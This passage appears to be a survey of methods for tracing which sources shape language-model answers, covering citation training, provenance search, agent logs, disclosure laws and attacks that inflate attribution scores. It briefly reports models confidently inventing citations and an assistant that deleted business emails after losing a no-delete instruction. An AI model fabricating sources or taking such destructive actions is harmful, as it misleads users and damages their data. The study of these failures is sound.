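| Search-R1, also rewarded for format | 48.8% | 24% | 3% |
| ReSearch | 39.6% | 71% | 88% |
| DeSA | 46.8% | 26% | 58% |

On harder questions that require facts from several documents, the share of reasoning that used the results fell to 56% for Search-R1, 59% for ReSearch and 16% for DeSA.

Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model's reasoning reflects its sources. The two versions of Search-R1 answered almost equally well, but the one that was also rewarded for following a set format often read its search results and then searched again without commenting on them. It kept searching until it reached the limit and had to answer.

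The search results probably shaped this agent's answers, even though its reasoning barely mentioned them. In the same comparison, a model that answered without searching got only 13% of the questions right, and training is unlikely to account for the whole difference. The judge would rate the agent's reasoning as unfaithful, which is fair as a description of the written record but doesn't mean that the agent ignored its sources. Conversely, an agent could pass the test by summarising a page accurately and then answer from memory.

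Only an intervention could separate these cases, such as changing a retrieved page and letting the agent continue from that point. Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, did something similar with reasoning alone, reversing the first step in 30 pieces of reasoning from an agent based on GPT-4o. The final answer stayed nearly the same in 77% of them, often because the agent noticed the contradiction later and corrected it. Altering a web page could also leave the answer nearly the same, which would be ambiguous because the agent might have read the page and rejected it.

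## Can a system record its sources as it answers?

Most of the methods so far start with a finished answer and work backwards. Another approach is to build a system that records its sources as it answers, for example by giving the model only the passages it will cite. Some of these records show which text the model had available, and others show which text would have been enough to produce the answer, but it is harder to show which text the model actually used.

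The text of the answer can't replace such a record. Mason and Anand (2026) proved in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* that if an invented study sounds as plausible as a real one, training can't teach a model to give one and withhold the other, because both answers earn the same reward. The proof assumes that supervisors see only the model's text and lack the resources to check it. Mason and Anand suggest that systems should also report signals from the computation, such as how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. In tests on four model families, this signal had an AUC of 0.757 for telling correct answers from fabrications. But it doesn't identify sources, and it was misleading for citations because the models produced invented ones with more confidence than real ones.

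### Choosing the passages first

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, reverse the usual order of writing and citing:

1. The model copies out the relevant phrases from the documents.
2. It sorts the phrases into ordered groups, one for each sentence of the answer.
3. It writes each sentence from its group and from the sentences it has already written.

In the third step, the model draws sentence $s_{i+1}$ from

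$$p(s_{i+1} \mid s_1, \dots, s_i, C_{i+1})$$

where $C_{i+1}$ is the group of phrases for that sentence. The group then serves as the citation, so nobody has to search for a source afterwards.

Human raters compared this method with one in which the model cites whole documents as it writes. Both used Google's Gemini Pro.

| Task | Method | Sentences fully supported | Tokens cited per sentence | Time to check |
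|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Cite documents | 87.6% | 2,153 | 59 seconds |
| Answering questions | Select first | 94.4% | 48 | 35 seconds |
| Summarising news | Cite documents | 89.3% | 844 | 47 seconds |
| Summarising news | Select first | 79.9% | 75 | 22 seconds |

The shorter citations roughly halved the checking time, but they supported fewer of the sentences in summaries. Selecting first was also slower, taking about 50 seconds for an average summary, compared with 9 seconds for the method that cites documents.

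If the model sees only the selected phrases in the third step, no other part of the documents can directly affect the sentence. In the version that people rated, however, the model could still read the surrounding text, because the last two steps were combined in a single call and the selected phrases were marked inside the original text. Of 109 sentences that raters judged unsupported, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same sentence as the marked phrase or the next one. In one summary, the model wrote "Obama's campaign finance report" where the marked text referred only to "the president". The name could have come from the surrounding text or from the model's memory.

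Slobodkin and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, with 447 million parameters, to write from the selected phrases alone. An automatic judge found support in those phrases for only 64% of its summary sentences and 53% of its sentences answering questions. The scores were low partly because the phrases were too short to make sense alone. Checking against the full sentences that contained the phrases raised the summary score to 80%, but the question score to only 56%.

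Even when the other documents are hidden, the model can add facts from memory. Memory can also influence which passage it selects. If a model has already learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany, it may select the passage that agrees and then write what it would have written anyway. This would still be post-rationalization, because the model would be choosing the citation to fit the answer, even though it does so before writing the sentence. The model also reads every document during selection, so a passage can affect the answer by making another passage look irrelevant, without appearing in the record.

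More detailed citations may not change what readers do with an answer. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) gave 26 researchers an interface that matched each claim in an answer with evidence from scientific papers. Participants trusted the model less than they did with ordinary citations, but they relied on its text about as much when editing it.

### Finding text that reproduces the answer

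A system can test whether a few sentences would have been enough to produce the answer, instead of restricting what the model reads. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, call a set of sentences verifiable provenance if the same model, given only those sentences and the same question, returns an equivalent answer. The set is minimal if removing any one sentence changes the answer. Journalists working with Lin and colleagues need such provenance for police records, where the name of an officer who used force may be somewhere in a 35-page file.

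Asking a model to list the sentences behind its answer doesn't work well. In tests of three older models on five sets of questions, the listed sentences reproduced the answer 65% of the time for GPT-4o mini, 74% for GPT-4o and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash.

Lin and colleagues' system, BLIP, searches for a set that passes the test:

1. Split the text into 20 blocks and rank them by their similarity to the question and answer.
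2. Add blocks in that order until the model gives the original answer. If about eight blocks aren't enough, switch to a binary search for the number needed.
3. Delete sentences from the remaining text in batches of one, two, four and so on, as long as the answer stays the same. After a deletion that changes the answer, restore the batch and start again with one sentence.

Deleting sentences in growing batches saves many runs. If the last 15 sentences are irrelevant, four deletions remove them all. For the recommended version of BLIP, the search took 1.1 to 1.4 times as much computation as answering the question, and the final set contained 3% to 11% of the text. On long scientific papers, deleting sentences one at a time from the full text took more than 100 times as much computation as answering the original question.

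Every set that BLIP returns reproduces the answer, because the search accepts only sets that pass a test for equivalent answers. This guarantee therefore depends on the test's accuracy. When two answers are worded differently, a language model judges whether they mean the same thing, and such judges were right about 94% of the time on sentence pairs with known labels.

BLIP also did well in tests where Lin and colleagues knew which data the answer required. It returned exactly the necessary rows for at least 96% of questions about tables of films and restaurants. In a small study, eight people rated the usefulness of its evidence at 4.75 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for passages from a similarity search.

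### Why being enough is weaker than being used

Even if a set of sentences is enough to reproduce an answer, the model may not have relied on them when it first gave that answer. BLIP runs the model on a new, much shorter prompt, and the model may reach the same answer in a different way.

If two passages state the same fact, either is enough, and BLIP's minimal set will contain only one of them. Which one it keeps depends on the ranking and the order of deletion, so it may not be the one the model used. If the model can answer without any text, the search may delete every sentence. An empty set would be informative, but sometimes one sentence remains because it triggers recall of something the model learned in training.

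The sentences in a minimal set may not support the answer. If someone asks when a paper was published, for example, the model may repeat its answer when given only an entry from that paper's reference list for a different paper published the same year. Lin and colleagues therefore let users ask for several minimal sets. Finding up to five raised the cost to about 1.8 times that of the original question.

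The problem is clearest in calculations. Suppose a text contains the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the model correctly gives their average as 3. Lin and colleagues point out that the number 3 alone has the same average, so it counts as a minimal set. But deleting the 3 wouldn't change the answer, since 1, 2, 4 and 5 also average 3. The supposed source is sufficient but not necessary, and nobody calculating the average would have relied on it alone. Lin and colleagues warn that their method is less useful for questions like this.

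### Rewarding citations that pass removal tests

A citation is more convincing if the cited text is enough for the statement and the statement also becomes less likely without it. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, train a model to write citations that pass both tests. The model first writes a statement $r$ and then cites numbered sentences $E$ from the context $C$. Two changes in log-probability measure the quality of the citation:

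$$\text{drop} = \log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

$$\text{hold} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)$$

The drop is the same log-probability drop that researchers use to test attribution methods, applied to the cited sentences. The hold is high if the statement stays probable when only those sentences remain. Adding them gives the reward:

$$\log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

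Suppose a statement has a probability of 0.5 with the full context, 0.05 without the cited sentences and 0.4 with only the cited sentences. The drop is 2.30 and the hold is −0.22, so the reward is 2.08.

The reward handles repeated facts better than BLIP's minimal sets do. If two sentences each state the same fact, citing only one earns nothing, because the other keeps the statement just as probable. Citing both earns the full reward. If the model would make the statement from memory, every citation earns about zero, and so does leaving the citation out, so the reward doesn't encourage the model to indicate that it didn't need a source.

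Chuang and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter model already trained to cite. For each statement, they sampled ten possible citations and kept the one with the highest reward. They then trained the model to prefer these citations to its original ones, using 2,000 documents and questions. The table shows citation F1, averaged over five datasets.

| Method | Citation F1 |
|---|---|
| Original model | 73.8 |
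| Choosing the best of ten citations | 77.5 |
| Training on the chosen citations | 77.9 |
| Training, then choosing the best of ten | 79.1 |

The training can go wrong if the preferred citations tend to be longer than the rejected ones. In one test, the average citation grew from 84 to 153 tokens, and F1 on HotpotQA fell from 64.1 to 60.5. Chuang and colleagues corrected this by adding random nearby sentences to the rejected citations, so that length no longer distinguished them from the preferred ones. F1 then rose to 71.5.

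These scores are based on GPT-4o's judgments of whether the cited sentences supported the statements, so the gains show that a reward based on removal improves support. The scores don't measure how often the trained model still cites sentences it didn't use. Measuring that would take a test such as planting words in other passages.

The model also still chooses each citation after writing the statement. Training changes which sentence numbers it writes, but may not change how it arrives at the statement. After training, the model writes citations without running a removal test, so each citation is a prediction of what the test would show. A system could run the test on every citation and save the result, using two extra passes through the model for each one. Like other removal tests, this would miss a passage that influenced the answer only through an earlier statement.

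### Naming a training document from memory

These designs all choose sources from the prompt, so none of them covers knowledge the model learned in training. To cite a training document, a model has to learn which document contains each fact.

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried this with a 1.1-billion-parameter model and 100,000 artificial documents about invented people. Each document had a label made from its subjects' surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They trained the model on the labelled documents, then used examples from half of them to teach it to answer questions and add the source document's label. They tested it on the other half.

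Putting the label only at the start or end of a document worked poorly. The model learned to connect the label with the whole document, but not with any single fact in it. Repeating the label after every sentence worked much better. The model then answered 88.8% of the questions correctly and ranked the right label first for 47.3% of those answers, so it got both right for about 42% of all questions. The repeated labels lengthened the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Khalifa and colleagues reduced this harm by using one label per document and having the model recite the rest of the document before giving the label.

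Real documents are harder because they describe the same facts in different words. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, used document titles as labels and trained models on Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and newly written fictional documents. Simply adding the title to each document had little effect. They then had language models write two kinds of exercises. Some named a document and asked about its contents, while others asked a question and required an answer that cited the titles of its supporting documents.

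The table shows the percentage of citations that were correct for a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Source of the questions | Titles added | Titles and exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1% | 30.9% |
| Web pages | 8.9% | 29.3% |
| Scientific papers | 2.4% | 32.6% |
| Fictional documents | 2.4% | 24.4% |

The exercises helped on every task, but at least two-thirds of the citations were still wrong. They also added seven times as much text as the original documents contained. At that ratio, a corpus the size of the one OLMoTrace searches would need about 32 trillion extra tokens. But the model can then cite sources without retrieving anything, whereas the retrieval method Huang and colleagues used for comparison needs about 130 times as many input tokens per question.

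Both systems restrict the model to existing labels, so it can't invent a document, but it can still guess a plausible title. To check for this, Huang and colleagues trained a model on the fictional documents alone and grouped the questions by how closely the correct title resembled the question and answer. Overall, 46.7% of the citations were correct, and 40% were correct even in the group with the least resemblance, so the model had learned more than how to match titles.

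### Was the named document the cause?

In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, a correct label identifies a document that shaped the answer, because each fact is about an invented person and appears in only one document. The same is nearly true of the fictional documents in *Cite Pretrain*, because the model could have learned their contents only from the documents themselves or from exercises based on them.

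A correct citation to Wikipedia is much weaker evidence that the cited article shaped the answer. Huang and colleagues' model scored 20.0% on the Wikipedia questions without any training on the labelled documents, partly because an article's title is often the name of its subject. The model may have learned the fact earlier from hundreds of other pages. Its citation would still count as correct, because citations are scored on whether the article supports the answer. To find out whether the article mattered, a researcher would have to train the model without it and without the exercises made from it.

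These models also write the label after the answer, so citing may be separate from answering here too. Similarly, a person may remember which textbook covers a fact that they learned from a friend.

### Keeping data where it can be deleted

Some developers avoid the need for retraining by keeping part of the data outside the weights. A nearest-neighbour language model has a store with an entry for every token in a set of documents. It holds the same kind of vote among similar stored states as TokenShapley, but uses the vote to write the answer instead of explaining it afterwards. The model mixes the vote with its own prediction:

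$$p(t) = \lambda\, p_{\text{store}}(t) + (1 - \lambda)\, p_{\text{model}}(t)$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.25 and the model alone gives "Lisbon" a probability of 0.4. The search finds three entries. Document A has 60% of the vote and document B has 20%, both for "Lisbon", while document C has 20% for "Porto". The final probability of "Lisbon" is $0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.4 = 0.5$. Document A supplied exactly $0.25 \times 0.6 = 0.15$ of that total.

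That share differs from the effect of deleting A. If A were deleted and no other entry took its place, B and C would each have half the vote, and the probability of "Lisbon" would fall by only 0.075, to 0.425. But the system can calculate this drop exactly by repeating the search, without retraining.

SILO, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, separates data by legal risk. Its developers trained the weights on public-domain and openly licensed text and kept riskier material, such as copyrighted books, in a store that the model consults only when it writes. If an author objects, the operator can delete the book from the store. FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, uses removable modules instead. Each data owner trains a module on their own data, and the operator can later leave that module out. This removes the owner's whole contribution at once, but it can't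 isolate the effect of one document because training mixes the documents together within a module, as in any other network.

In both designs, deletion is exact only for the part the operator removes, because the shared weights may have learned the same facts from a review, a quotation or an unlabelled copy. A store also needs about two terabytes for a billion tokens, at 1,024 numbers per token and two bytes per number, and the model has to search it for every token it writes.

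### Logging what an agent read

An agent can draw on text from web pages, tools, saved memories and earlier turns of the conversation, and a log can record all of it as it arrives. In *LMLineage*, Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026) describe a system that keeps such a log while the agent runs, without changing the model or delaying its answers. They work at Lenovo and have filed a patent application for the system's method of linking sentences to sources, so they have an interest in its success.

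The log records events directly, but LMLineage infers the links between sentences and inputs afterwards:

1. For each sentence in the output, find the stretch of text in each input document that matches it best.
2. Compare the meaning of the sentence with that of each stretch, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning.
3. Link the sentence to the document with the highest similarity.
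4. Use the similarity as the confidence in the link and assign the remainder to the model's own knowledge.

In one session, the system attributed 72% of a sentence to the user's prompt and 28% to the model. These figures come from a similarity score, so they don't measure how much each source influenced the sentence. If the agent had paraphrased the prompt more freely, the score would have been lower and the model's percentage higher, even if all the information still came from the prompt.

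Hou and colleagues tested whether the system could identify each sentence's source as the user's prompt, the web or the model itself. It was right for 66% to 79% of sentences from three models. The test used only ten questions in Chinese, and a language model helped to produce the labels. Hou and colleagues also made those labels for a fourth model's answers and reused them for the three tested models, which makes the scores hard to interpret.

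A simpler method that compared each output sentence with every input sentence scored only 41% to 57%. A web page could have thousands of sentences and the user's prompt only two or three, so the page often had the closest match by chance. LMLineage reduces this bias by taking one stretch from each document, but it can also wrongly credit the prompt instead of the page. In seven of ten simulated sessions, it linked none of the answer to the web page on the first topic because the user's question resembled the answer more closely.

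The log is more reliable than these links. If it is complete, it shows which text the agent received and when, so it can rule out as a source any page that arrived after the agent wrote the sentence. It can also show that something was missing from the agent's input. Hou and colleagues mention an assistant that deleted business emails after its software shortened the conversation and dropped an instruction not to delete anything. A copy of each prompt would show when the instruction disappeared.

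A log can't show that the agent used a page it received. But if the log contains the full prompt for every call to the model, along with the model's version and settings, an investigator can later run a removal test by deleting one page from a saved prompt, repeating that step several times and checking whether the agent still writes the same thing.

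## What else must hold before a record of sources can be trusted?

A record can list exactly the passages that changed an answer and still mislead its reader. Benchmarks test whether each link between a source and a statement is right, but not where the source got its information, whether an outsider can check the record, whether anyone gains by distorting it, or what the record shows when an answer has no clear source.

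### Two citations, one witness

Suppose a model's answer includes the claim that a factory fire injured 40 people and cites two newspaper articles. Both articles give that figure, so they support the claim, and the model processed both, so the citations may also be faithful. But both newspapers copied the number from one wire report, a story that a news agency supplies to many papers. If the agency's reporter misheard the number, both articles are wrong.

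If two reporters each get a figure wrong one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong only one time in a hundred. If both copy a report that is wrong one time in ten, both will be wrong one time in ten, so the second citation adds no evidence. Reynolds (2026) argues more generally in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* that a system can detect and repair new errors only if it has sufficiently independent routes to the facts.

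Removal tests can't reveal that two articles took a figure from the same source. Deleting one article doesn't change the answer because the other still has the figure, and the same would happen if the articles were independent. The record therefore needs to trace each article's information back to its origin. Credit lines, publication times and identical sentences often reveal this.

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, explain why attribution methods don't provide complete lineage. These methods estimate which inputs influenced an output, while a system with complete lineage can look up the records that contributed to it. They argue that retrieval restores lineage only as far as the retrieved document. Their company builds the alternative they recommend, but the distinction doesn't depend on that product.

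Tracing every claim to its origin would take far more work than answering the question, and the chain has no natural end. The agency's reporter relied on a hospital spokesperson, who relied on a list of admissions. That is a good reason to limit the search, and a system could trace only the claims for which it presents several sources as agreeing. A reader who takes two citations as confirmation only needs to know whether both rely on the same earlier source.

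### When a model wrote the cited page

The chain of sources is harder to follow when a language model wrote the cited page, because the page may have no source beyond what that model learned in training. If a model cites a page that an earlier version of itself wrote, the citation may lead back to much the same training data.

In *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026) looked for AI-written pages among the citations in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, for queries where bad information can do serious harm. The Overviews cited AI-written pages more often than human-written ones, even after the researchers accounted for search rank. Most of the difference came from cited pages that were not among the search results the researchers had retrieved.

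Lambert's *10.4% of AI Overview Citations are AI-Generated* reports a study of 29,000 queries about health, finance, law and politics by Originality.ai, which sells an AI detector. The detector classed as AI-written 7.7% of the cited pages that were in the top 100 search results and 12.8% of those that weren't. Both studies took their queries from the same dataset and may overlap, so they shouldn't count as two independent findings.

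In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search systems. They could extract text from 19,154 of the cited pages, and a different detector classed about 16% of these as AI-written. The share ranged from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Microsoft's Copilot. In tests, the detector wrongly flagged none of 200 human-written texts, but it missed 31% of articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. If it missed the same proportion of AI-written pages among those cited, the true share would be about 23%.

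An AI-written page isn't necessarily wrong, as Allaham and Diakopoulos acknowledge. Someone may have checked it carefully, or it may summarise a good source. A record can therefore include such pages, but they shouldn't count as independent confirmation unless the record shows where their information came from.

The same problem arises when developers train one model on another's output, which is called distillation. Attribution might correctly identify a generated document as the source of an answer, but the information in that document came from the generating model's training data, which another company may hold. Reading the document may not show what the new model learned from it either. In subliminal learning, one model passed on its preference for an animal to another through sequences of numbers that never mentioned the animal.

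### What outsiders can inspect

Outsiders can check an attribution to training data only if they have some access to the data. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo models, so OLMoTrace can search all of it. The Swiss model Apertus and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 were also trained on openly available data. The leading commercial models come with, at most, summaries of their training data.

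The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain.

| Material | What the template requires |
|---|---|
| Websites the developer scraped | The top 10% of domain names, by amount of content |
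| Large public datasets | Names and links |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images or another type |
| Output of other AI models | Names of any general-purpose models on the market, with links to their summaries |
| Total amount of text | One of three ranges, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens |
| Passages retrieved while answering | Nothing, unless the model learns from them |

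A publisher could learn from the list that its website was among the most heavily scraped, but not which articles the developer used. A website that isn't on the list could still be among the other 90% of scraped domains. The Commission recommends, but doesn't require, that developers answer questions about unlisted domains. Its AI Office checks whether developers have filled in the template properly, not whether they trained on a particular work.

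*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries in January 2026. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule requiring them on 2 August, and it can seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By then there were many more summaries, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. None of them mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training.

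California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) reports that developers must disclose in the summary where the data came from, when they collected it, and whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information.

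Neither law would let anyone trace a single answer to its sources, because the summaries describe whole collections. Tracing requires individual documents and a way to test their effect on the model. Even a complete list of documents would show only what could have shaped the answer. The EU template does help with distillation, since its links between summaries let a reader follow the chain from one model to another, but they don't let the reader trace individual documents.

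Developers object that even summaries reveal too much. xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued to block AB 2013, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law, and IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes an appeal. The objection has some force because a company's choice of data can be valuable to competitors, and a record that names individual documents would reveal much more than a summary.

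Outsiders can check a record of sources without the developer publishing everything. An independent auditor could search the corpus in private and report whether it contains a given document, and how many copies. This would also avoid spreading personal information further, as publishing the corpus would. To test influence, the auditor could choose documents for the developer to leave out of a new training run, though this is realistic only for fine-tuning. For passages in a prompt, the user could keep the log and decide who may test it, since saved prompts may contain private emails or medical details.

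### When a higher score pays

Attribution scores become a target when money depends on them. Suppose a developer pays publishers according to how much their articles influence a model's answers. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, study a simple scheme of this kind. For each answer, the $k$ highest-scoring documents each earn a fixed amount, so a publisher's share of the money is

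$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{number of top-}k\text{ places its documents win}}{k \times \text{number of answers}}$$

With 100 answers and $k = 10$, there are 1,000 paid places. A publisher that wins 50 of them gets 5% of the money. If it raises its scores enough to win 150, it gets 15%, and the extra 10% comes from other publishers even if its articles are no more useful than before. The cutoff makes small score increases worthwhile, because the tenth document earns the full amount and the eleventh earns nothing.

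Wang and colleagues found that contributors could raise their payments by making small changes to genuine data before handing it over. Their payments rose to at least 1.85 times the original amount, and to more than six times in the most successful case. The contributors didn't need to see the model's weights. The researchers tested image classification and text generation, and assumed that most of the training data stayed the same from one round of payment to the next.

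The company that trains the model may also have a stake in the scores. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, studied how a dishonest trainer could change a model's influence scores while keeping its accuracy similar. On three image datasets, the trainer could move a chosen example to the top of the ranking in 64% to 88% of attempts while losing at most three percentage points of accuracy. The models were simple linear classifiers, so the rates may be very different for a language model. Yadav and colleagues also proved that no choice of model can manipulate the scores of certain examples.

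In this case no one has tampered with the influence calculation, so an auditor who repeats it will get the same misleading scores. Detecting the manipulation requires access to the training process or its logs. A benchmark can't rule it out, because the scores may be accurate for the manipulated model.

Publishers can also influence citations. Allaham and Diakopoulos mention companies that promote AI-written pages ranking their own products first. If a search system paid for each citation, many more people would have a reason to publish pages designed to be cited. Dividing credit equally among sources wouldn't prevent this, since a publisher can gain by posting the same page twice.

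Many uses of attribution don't create these incentives. An engineer looking for mislabelled examples in the company's own data has no reason to falsify the scores, so defending against manipulation would waste effort. Publishers and developers can also avoid the problem by agreeing on a flat fee for a whole archive. This seems safer for now, although it doesn't pay publishers according to their actual influence. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) notes that research on attribution rarely considers participants who manipulate scores, so good results on honest data are weak evidence that a method would work as a basis for payment.

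### Stating uncertainty

When a record lists sources without confidence levels, readers can't tell a guess from a tested link. Vandeventer and colleagues propose that a system's stated confidence should match how often it is right, and that the system should decline to answer when the evidence falls below a set threshold. For sources, this means that if a record gives 1,000 links a confidence of 80%, a tester who deletes the linked passages should find that about 800 of the links affected the answer.

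Asking the model how confident it is won't produce such figures. When Mason and Anand tried this with four model families, the AUC for telling correct answers from inventions was 0.28 to 0.36, which means that, given one of each, the models were usually more confident in the invention. They were most confident about plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name.

Removal tests can support more careful entries, including ones that name no source:

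| What the tests find | What the record could say |
|---|---|
| The answer becomes much less likely without A | The answer depended on A |
| Either A or B is enough | A or B, either sufficient |
| The answer is just as likely without any passages | The model could have answered from training |
| The prompt contained no documents | Mostly from training |
| Training documents were tested, but no small group had a clear effect | No identifiable source |

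A removal test that finds no effect isn't enough to record an answer as "mostly from training", because the model may still have taken the answer from a passage.

A record's confidence in its claims about pretraining documents usually can't be calibrated. A tester can delete thousands of passages from prompts and count how often the record was right, but can't repeat a large model's pretraining thousands of times to test documents the same way. A percentage next to a pretraining document would therefore overstate what is known.

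Readers who see "no identifiable source" have nothing to check, but they know to look for evidence elsewhere. If an answer from memory carries a citation, they may assume that someone has already found that evidence. A more serious worry is that developers could use the phrase to avoid naming sources they could identify. If a developer pays for each source it identifies, it saves money whenever the record lists none. The rule for leaving an answer unattributed should therefore be fixed in advance, and outsiders should be able to test a sample of those answers.

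### When support is enough

Most users could reasonably reply that they need none of this. Someone who asks when a bridge opened wants the right year, and can check it against a reliable page without access to the model. If the page gives that year, it makes no difference to them whether the model read the page, remembered the date or guessed. A post-rationalized citation to a good page is also more useful to them than a faithful citation to a bad one.

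Much work remains on support alone. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined AI Overviews for medical questions and estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that cited them. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements. Fixing these errors would help a patient reading the answers far more than measuring which page influenced the wording.

Readers can't be expected to find all the errors. The Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that they very rarely clicked on the sources cited in Google's AI summaries. Search companies would have to check that the cited sources support an answer before showing it, which is much easier than tracing which sources shaped it. For everyday questions, this check seems the right priority.

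Knowing that a page supports an answer isn't enough to assign credit and payment. A scheme that paid on that basis would reward the publisher of whichever page the system cited, even if the information came from someone else's reporting.

To debug a model that keeps repeating a false claim, a developer also needs to know which sources caused it to do so. Pages that state the claim are easy to find, but removing them won't correct the model if it learned the claim from other documents or inferred it from text that never states it.

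Whether sources are independent matters to ordinary readers too. Both newspapers in the factory fire example fully support the figure of 40 injured, so both citations would pass a support check. But both papers got the figure from the same reporter, and a reader needs to know that to judge whether anyone has confirmed it.
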